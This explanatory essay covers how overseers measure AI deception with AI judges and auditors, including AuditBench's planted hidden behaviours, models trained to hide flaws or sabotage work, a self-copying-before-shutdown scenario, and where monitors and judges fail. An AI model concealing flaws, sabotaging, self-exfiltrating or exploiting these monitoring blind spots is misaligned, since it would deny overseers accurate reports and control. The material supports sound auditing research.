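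Suppose the judge that produced the overseer's 3% figure catches 80% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The true share of deceptive conversations is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%, which is about 13 of the 1,000 conversations. The judge flags about 10 of these and misses about 3. It also flags about 20 of the 987 honest conversations, so about two-thirds of its flags are false despite a false-alarm rate of only 2%.

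The proportion of false flags depends heavily on how common deception is. The table applies the same judge to 10,000 conversations.

| True share | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% |

An overseer who learned to trust this judge's flags when the assistant often misbehaved would therefore trust them too much after the developers had fixed most of the problem.

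The uncorrected figure can also be too low. Lee and colleagues derive the true share at which false alarms and missed cases cancel out, which is about 9% for this judge. The dashboard overstates deception when the true share is lower, because false alarms then outnumber missed cases, and understates it when the share is higher.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The overseer's company has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of checks. Suppose people read 200 conversations and found them all honest, but the judge flagged 4 of them, giving the 2% false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.8% to 5%.

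If the tool wrongly flags 0.8% of honest conversations, the corrected share of deceptive conversations is about 2.8%. If it wrongly flags 3%, honest conversations alone would produce about 30 flags, and the corrected share is zero. At 5% the formula gives a negative number, which statisticians replace with zero. So the tool could flag 3% of all conversations whether about 2.8% of them are deceptive or none are.

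Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Write *s* for the flagged share among *n* conversations, *t* for the corrected share, *d* for the detection rate, measured on *m*₁ deceptive conversations, and *f* for the false-alarm rate, measured on *m*₀ honest ones. The variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁] / (*d* − *f*)²

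If the 80% detection rate comes from detecting 40 of 50 deceptive conversations, the interval for the true share, with Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, runs from zero to about 4%. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, and almost none from uncertainty about the detection rate. Running more audits would do little to narrow the interval. Checking 2,000 honest conversations instead of 200 would lower its upper end to about 3%, if the false-alarm rate stayed at 2%. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten honest and ten deceptive conversations, then more checks on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

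The overseer can also read the 30 flagged transcripts. If 10 of them contain real deception, she can divide 10 by a detection rate of 0.8 to estimate that there are about 13 deceptive conversations in total, without knowing the false-alarm rate. Even one clear lie would show that the true share isn't zero. Reading them all takes about 30 hours if the transcripts are long, and she still has to rely on someone's estimate of the detection rate.

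### Error rates borrowed from another model

When developers update the assistant, the company may want to reuse the judge's old error rates to avoid paying for new human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if deception becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

That condition can easily fail. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when researchers compare two models using error rates measured on only one of them. Suppose the new assistant deceives users exactly as often as the old one, but its more emphatic style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%. The dashboard would show about 4% instead of 3%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives about 2.5%, so the new assistant would seem to deceive users twice as often as the old one.

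The correction magnifies such mistakes because it divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a difference known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags deceptive and honest conversations equally often. When *J* is 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share.

Fiedler also tested the problem on real data, using judges that marked two models' exam answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The interval around the second figure included zero, so the judge may have been no better than chance on Gemma's answers. On these questions, a comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

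Another method, PPI++, starts from the share of cases that people find in a labelled sample. It then adjusts this share according to how much more or less often the judge flags cases in the full set than in the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, it stayed accurate when the judge's error rates differed between models, because it used labels for each model. But Lee and colleagues found that methods of this kind can give biased results when the labelled sample differs from the full set. An overseer can avoid both problems by having people label a random sample of the new assistant's own conversations, though she has to pay for new labels after each update.

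### Planted-flaw tests

A random sample works badly for measuring how often a tool detects a rare behaviour. If 1.3% of conversations are deceptive, people would have to read about 3,900 to find 50 deceptive ones. An automated auditor's detection rate is even harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws to check the auditor's findings against.

To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a known hidden behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often they identify it. In 2025 Anthropic ran this test with human auditors. One group trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four other teams investigated the model, and the three with access to its training data found the objective.

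People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. So later in 2025 Anthropic built AI agents that could repeat it from the same starting point, and tested three kinds.

An investigator agent attempted the same challenge as the human teams. It could chat with the target, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If their failures were independent, at least one of ten agents would succeed about 75% of the time. The combined rate may be lower because the agents tended to miss the same things, or because a correct finding was hard to pick out among the wrong ones. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the agent, so the agent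 might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

An evaluation agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. A red-teaming agent held hundreds of probing conversations to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

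### AuditBench

These tests used only a few planted flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models trained with 14 hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on a wider range of flaws. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

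Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant it, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. To hide it, they trained the model not to confess, either by giving it only good answers to imitate or by also penalising confessions. They report that before the training to hide the behaviour, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. After training that penalised confessions, these rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

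The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. The researchers tested it in 13 configurations, one with only these abilities and 12 that each added a different tool. They ran each configuration 896 times, 16 times on every target. In each run, the agent worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted up to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any of the guesses described the planted behaviour.

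Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026 that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. The current version of their paper gives slightly different figures, some of which appear below.

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
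| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's reply. The helper is another model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results to the agent.

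User sampling, for example, can expose a behaviour that ordinary questions miss. The model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally until somebody mentions working at Anthropic, so the agent rarely discovered the behaviour through conversation alone. User sampling made the model write users' messages, and it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work there too and noticed that the model's responses changed. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

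### From evidence to the right conclusion

Before running full audits, the researchers tested whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this simpler test but didn't help the agent much. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and offer three explanations.

Agents may not use a tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried text completion. The helper made such a difference because it tried many prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

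A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read summaries of Petri audits questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found deference to users who are wrong more often (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri), but found withholding of information from users who might harm animals less often (in 37 runs, compared with 60). Most of Petri's default scenarios concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble.

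Honesty steering, which changes a target's internal activity to make it more honest, did more harm. Steered targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones.

An agent may have good evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A tool that examines the target's internal activity found concepts related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another target becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

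An overseer who reads only the auditor's final report may miss evidence she needs that appears in the transcripts. If a vendor says that its tool surfaces 80% of planted behaviours, she should ask whether that means the evidence appeared somewhere in the output or that the auditor identified the behaviour.

### Ten guesses and no clean models

A success rate of 58% on AuditBench means that in 58% of runs, the agent's list of up to ten guesses included the right answer. The agent's instructions encouraged it to submit close to ten. If every list had ten entries and each successful list contained one match, about one guess in 17 would name the planted behaviour. An overseer given such a list would still have to work out which entry, if any, was right.

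The judge that decides on each list can also make mistakes. Its instructions require a guess to capture the core of the behaviour, so "the model is biased" should not count. But a lenient judge could raise the success rate even if the auditor had not improved.

AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Every target has a planted flaw, and the agent's instructions include this fact, so an auditor that accused every model of something would not be penalized for doing so. The benchmark can therefore help researchers choose between auditing tools, but overseers can't use it to judge how seriously to take an accusation against a model that may have no flaw.

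To measure false alarms, researchers have to include benign models in the test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing process on five models. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

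The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but its overall report omitted this evidence and averaging the scores hid it. All five models often misbehaved in less serious ways, so the average scores barely separated two of the saboteurs from the benign models. The researcher found these two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

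The result is encouraging, but five models are too few for precise error rates. An auditor who detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. One who wrongly accuses half of all benign models would still clear both of them one time in four. The benign models also raised some suspicion. In one transcript, a benign model that was supposed to monitor another system gave a clearly false report, which a real audit would have had to investigate further.

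The saboteurs were easier to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to evade audits. The team acknowledges that subtle underperformance, which looks like an honest mistake in any single transcript, would be much harder to catch.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw. She runs an auditor that detects half of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, and it finds none.

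Out of 1,000 models like this one, about 100 would have the flaw and 900 would not. The auditor would catch 50 of the flawed models and give the other 950 models a clean report, including 50 that have the flaw. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that this model has the flaw from about 10% to 50/950, or about 5%.

The result depends on how likely she thought a flaw was beforehand. The same report would lower an estimate of 50% to 33%, and an estimate of 1% to about 0.5%. To get from 10% to 1% with a single audit, she would need an auditor that detects about 91% of such flaws.

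False alarms make both clean reports and flags less informative. If the auditor also flagged 20% of sound models, a clean report would leave a 6.5% chance of a flaw, and a flag would raise the chance only to 22%, rather than to 100% as it would with no false alarms.

A second clean audit would reduce the chance of a flaw from about 5% to 2.7% if its errors were independent of the first audit's. But with the same auditor they probably aren't. In AuditBench, the agent that could only converse with the model found the animal-welfare behaviour in almost every run and the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in very few. If an auditor always finds half of all flaws and never finds the other half, its average detection rate is 50%, but repeating a clean audit gives no new information. A different auditor helps only if it can find flaws that the first one misses.

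A clean result may also mean the audit never gave the target a real opportunity to misbehave. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which a model had an ordinary task and a separate chance to weaken some control over itself. In one scenario, it could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, but the transcripts showed they had not noticed the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered copying themselves.

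### Planted and natural flaws

The calculation requires a detection rate for the kind of flaw a real model might have. Tests with planted flaws provide that rate only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

Measured detection rates may be too high, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But the AuditBench models were specifically trained to conceal their flaws, and a natural flaw that nobody has trained a model to hide might be easier to find.

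In AuditBench, the agent's success rate varied with how the audited models had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups covered the same 14 behaviours.

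The best tool can also depend on the models being tested. Text completion with the helper reached 86.6% on the easier group of models. On the harder group, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent do worse. A company that had tested its auditor only on the easier models would have chosen tools that exploit a weakness real flaws may not have.

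For the overseer with a 10% prior, a clean audit would lower the chance of a flaw to about 5% if the detection rate were 51.3%, and to about 8% if it were 22.2%. Nobody knows which group natural flaws resemble more, if either. These rates also come from an agent that knew there was a flaw and had ten guesses, so an auditor that has to decide whether to report a flaw at all may well detect fewer.

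Researchers can check whether planting a flaw in a model has damaged it in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that the altered model should reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. It also considers whether the model's written reasoning and internal activity still look natural. For six earlier projects, including Anthropic's model with the secret objective, it lists a measured rate of the planted behaviour but only partial checks, or none, of general conversational ability and naturalness.

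AuditBench reports an unplanned flaw that came to light through such checks. Some of the models didn't stop at the end of an answer but went on to write the user's reply. The flaw came from an error in the training data and affected about a fifth of the audit transcripts examined. An auditor that reported it would have described the model correctly and still scored nothing. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst case, the share of answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

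Tests on real incidents avoid the problem of artificial flaws but have other problems. *how good are slop vestigators*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, describes a benchmark built from the logs of an obscure German wiki that a group of OpenAI agents had used as a message board. Human investigators had already published a report on the incident. Twelve AI models had up to two hours to write their own reports from the logs, and another model compared these with 38 findings from the human report. The score also depended on how well each report's opening summary conveyed the main story.

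Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although in some runs it refused to continue and an older model took over. More time often raised scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. The length limit also lowered some models' scores, because they had to leave material out. When the researchers asked for longer reports, GPT-6 Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points.

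The 51.5% figure measures how much of the human report an AI investigator reconstructed from logs of a known incident, so it isn't a detection rate for flawed models. The AI investigator gets no credit for true findings that the human investigators missed. The benchmark also includes no logs from periods without an incident, so it can't be used to measure how often an AI investigator would report an incident that never happened.

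## Errors shared by the auditor and the audited system

A second judge, like a second auditor, helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of deceptive conversations. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If their errors correlate, the overlap is larger:

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the share of deceptive conversations that each judge misses, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, both judges miss 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% of them. That is 12 out of 100 deceptive conversations, instead of 4 if the errors were uncorrelated, because the second judge misses 60% of the cases the first missed.

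The audited model can also share errors with the model that judges it. If developers trained both on similar material, both may treat flattery as ordinary politeness. The judge then won't flag the audited model for flattering its users.

### Evidence that models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

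The team then used some of these models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a shared mistake counted as a right answer. They underrated more accurate models because a judge that got a question wrong marked the right answer as wrong. When an assistant is more capable than its judge, an overseer may therefore see correct answers reported as failures.

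Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair already labelled as better. Each judge chose the better reply 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three judges with 92% accuracy and independent errors.

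The same study converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is 1.4 for the three judges. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average correlation between leading models and much weaker open-weight models (which anyone can download) was only 0.07.

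*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation, 0.39, could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and about one in eleven of those answers was wrong.

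A judge counts as "wrong" here when it disagrees with the majority of 100 people. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided people most. But most of the shortfall remained after Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item, so ambiguity does not seem to be the main explanation.

### Judges that favour their own output

Researchers first studied much of this problem as self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles, and all three favoured their own. GPT-4 could also distinguish its summaries from those of people and the other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and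 Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models' self-preference also increased.

AI judges can favour their own work even when the marking criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check and measured how often each judge passed work that had failed. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, self-preference was statistically clear for only two of twelve judges, but on programming problems it was clear for most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own programs about 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often. GPT-5's ratio compares small numbers, because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but its errors were concentrated in its judgements of its own work.

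A judge may pass its own faulty program because it misreads the problem the same way it did when writing the program, rather than because it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to prefer the substitute, authorship couldn't explain its choice. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On one set of tasks, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B had preferred its own inferior replies 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it preferred comparable substitutes.

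How an overseer should fix the problem depends on its cause. If the judge favours its own style, a judge from another model family should do better. If the question is too hard for the judge, another judge of similar ability will probably fail too, and the overseer needs a more capable judge or a different kind of check.

Using a different model from the target's family as judge doesn't avoid favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight families, with no judge rating its own replies. It compared how different judges rated the same family, because comparing one judge's ratings of different families would make a judge from a strong family look biased when its relatives really are better. Judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than outside judges did. Their relatives' text was also more predictable to them, and adjusting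 for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore be part of the cause, though the comparison can't establish that.

### Self-preference in judgments of safety

A judge's general leniency can also look like self-preference. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favour its own family because it judged all models leniently. No material self-preference remained after the researchers corrected for this. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference after controls, although the judges varied widely.

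Other studies suggest that some AI judges favor replies from their own model family. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable for child safety when it came from their own family, even after the study controlled for strictness and reply quality. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, a Gemini judge rated its own replies 0.99 points higher than judges from two other companies did. But it also scored all replies about 0.7 points higher on average than they did, so perhaps only 0.3 points of the gap are specific to its own replies.

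General leniency can do as much damage as favouritism. In the same study, the Gemini judge flagged failures of "boundary safety" in 5.4% of the relevant turns and GPT-5 flagged them in 28.6%, so an overseer's dashboard could show either rate for the same conversations, depending on which model was the judge.

Hiding the models' names is easy, but it seems to do little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. A judge can apparently favour familiar text without being told who wrote it.

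### What a panel of judges can repair

A common remedy is to have several models from different families judge each transcript and take a majority vote. This works well against errors that only one judge makes. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families, the panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained.

A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted. Better ways of combining votes may not help much. Kohli tried several, including giving more weight to more accurate judges, and recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel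 had lost to correlated errors.

These results are consistent with earlier work in which panels beat single judges. Kohli explains that the earlier work compared panels with the average judge, while the newer work compares them with the best one. An overseer without labelled transcripts doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel may still be her safest choice.

Averaging scores can also let one biased judge decide a close comparison. *K-Bench* (2026) used three judges to score models on scientific tasks, and two of the judges were also being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge to rank itself first, but its scores determined the order at the top of the combined table. *K-Bench* prefers the ranking by the judge that was not being tested. Overseers can likewise exclude the target and its relatives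 from the panel.

Choosing a judge from a different model family is not enough to prevent bias from shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after controlling for accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more similar as the models became more capable, so a panel of the best models from several companies may be less varied than it appears.

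Adding weaker models to a panel of judges brings in different errors, but also more of them. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together were right on 93.3%. On pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three together scored 68.0%. But the three averaged about 71% individually, so the larger panel was hardly more accurate than a typical one of them.

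The overseer can measure the overlap directly. If people have identified 50 deceptive conversations, she can run both judges on them and count how many neither judge flags. If each judge misses 20%, they should miss about two of the same conversations if their errors are independent, and about six if the correlation is 0.5. Fifty conversations won't give a precise rate, but six joint misses would be a good reason to look for another kind of check, such as human readers or code that compares the assistant's claims with the database.

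An overseer should be wary of a vendor that counts votes as separate observations. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of replies produce 1,000 votes, but still on only 100 pairs. On one set of tasks, Hossain and colleagues found that a difference between two sets of replies looked statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

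### Who runs the tool

An audit isn't independent if the target's developer runs it, even when the panel's errors are independent. The developer can choose the scenarios, the judges and the cutoff, and decide which results to publish. It also gains from a favourable result, and even an honest team may stop looking for faults sooner when the figures are good.

Anthropic's index of research automation has both kinds of dependence. In a September 2026 post, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, and disclosed that its own models made the ratings. If those models overestimate Claude's contribution, the 26% is too high. A constant bias would distort the trend less, but outsiders can't tell from the published shares whether the bias was constant.

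Anthropic's transfer of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs addresses part of this problem. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral and credible. Anthropic can no longer adjust Petri alone to suit its models, but it is still assessing its own product when it uses Petri on a new Claude model. The judge model that a user selects also makes the same errors regardless of who maintains Petri.

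Yorke notes that the EU AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside assessor. Other categories can involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

A serious argument for developers doing much of the work themselves is that they know things outsiders don't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Access also made a difference in Anthropic's test with human auditors, where the three teams that could search the training data found the hidden objective. An outside auditor without such access might make errors that are independent of the audited system's, but make many more of them.

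The argument supports involving developers, but it doesn't show that they should be the only assessors. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found weaknesses in both the data and the reasoning when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR questions the report's survey evidence, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objects that the report overlooks how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely.

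In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both commitments are voluntary. The evaluators would have inside access and less reason than the companies' own staff to welcome a good result. But if they relied on the same few leading models as judges, they would still miss the problems that all those models miss.

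## What overseers must be able to inspect

Inside access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to outside evaluators, can cover several things, and people call all of them "transparency". An overseer who asks for transparency about the 3% figure on her dashboard might receive a study of the assistant's neural network, the source code of the audit software, a table of the judge's past errors, or the 1,000 transcripts, each of which would help her answer a different question.

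Seeing an AI system's inner workings would show an overseer how it produces its replies. Explanation methods give a partial view. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes LIME, which uses a simple model to approximate how a complicated program arrived at one prediction. If the program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and a lack of fatigue counted against it. Such evidence still needs interpretation. In AuditBench, an agent with a tool for examining a target model's internal activity missed that the model was cheating on programming problems.

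Anyone can read Petri's code, but the judge that a user connects to it is often a commercial model whose developer keeps its weights secret (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour).

A tool's track record is the history of its right and wrong readings. The inner workings of two judges may be equally hard to understand, even if people have measured the error rates of only one.

The records behind a reading are the transcripts, scores and settings that produced it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) defines "epistemic access" as a user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of a system's output. Citations alone do not provide this access. If an auditor's finding cites message 14, for example, the overseer has epistemic access only if she can open the message, judge whether it supports the finding, and have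 the finding removed from the total if it doesn't.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in his work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person when she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature prevents her from knowing them all.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) treats the relevant elements as the steps that would justify the result. A person may not know these steps because she has no access to them, or because there are too many for her to check. Opacity also depends on what she already knows. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can account for every step of a tiny program that prints "hello world", but programs soon become too long for her to do this.

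A judge model performs far too many operations for a person to check. One with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads. For a transcript of 20,000 tokens, that is about 2.8 quadrillion operations, and a person who checked one every second would need almost 90 million years. The judge's developer could give overseers access to the weights, but nobody could follow all the steps.

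The overseer can check other parts of her evidence by hand, such as the calculation that 30 flags in 1,000 conversations is 3%. But if justification required her to inspect every step, she could never be justified in believing a judge's label, and scientists could not be justified in believing most of their simulations.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek avoid that conclusion by adapting Goldman's process reliabilism to computers. Their view, computational reliabilism, can be set out as an argument.

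1. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process.
2. A computer process can be reliable even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. Evidence from outside the process, such as a comparison of its results with observations, can show that it is reliable.
4. A person who relies on such evidence must have reasons to trust the methods that produced it.
5. So a person can be justified in believing the result of an opaque process, and can defend that belief without surveying the steps.

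Requiring reasons to trust the methods goes beyond Goldman's theory, under which a reliable process justifies a belief even if no one has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out why scientists test so carefully. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which begins with random starting positions. If the program that generates those positions doesn't make them random, researchers can't trust the results, so they need reasons to trust that program too.

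Those grounds will depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain of methods ends. The history of the thermometer suggests that it doesn't have to end in a perfect standard, because people can correct imperfect methods by comparing them with one another.

They name four sources of evidence, and all of them have counterparts for a judge:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification asks whether the program correctly carries out the intended calculation, and validation asks whether its results match the world. For the overseer's tool, engineers can verify the software that counts the flags, and people can validate the labels by reading transcripts.
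- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers look for results that several different models share. In one comparison, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, but one had 5 to 10% more of the population infected. The timing was robust and the size was less so. Judges that agree provide weaker support, because they often share errors.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Engineers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't. A scoring instruction that has survived years of use has some support that a new one lacks.
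- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and recognise implausible results. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself for most simulations, although climate scientists have to rely on it more because they have too little data for full validation.

Durán's later chapter extends the view to machine learning. It sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three kinds: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and acceptance by communities that debate and test the results. He argues that good technical performance is necessary but not enough.

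His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either. Durán concludes that the network's output did not justify Wu and Zhang in believing that somebody is a criminal.

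Durán treats the case as a failure of transparency because he counts the appeal to accuracy as an appeal to the network's inner workings. That seems wrong, since people measure accuracy by comparing outputs with labels, and he lists it among his own outside indicators. The example is better evidence that a single kind of indicator can mislead. Even if a judge agrees with human readers 95% of the time, an overseer still has to ask whether the behavior they label "deceptive" actually is.

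Outside review can correct results that pass technical tests. In 2020 researchers used an AI search system, BenevolentAI, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted limits on its use. Outside readers likewise went through the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and disputed them.

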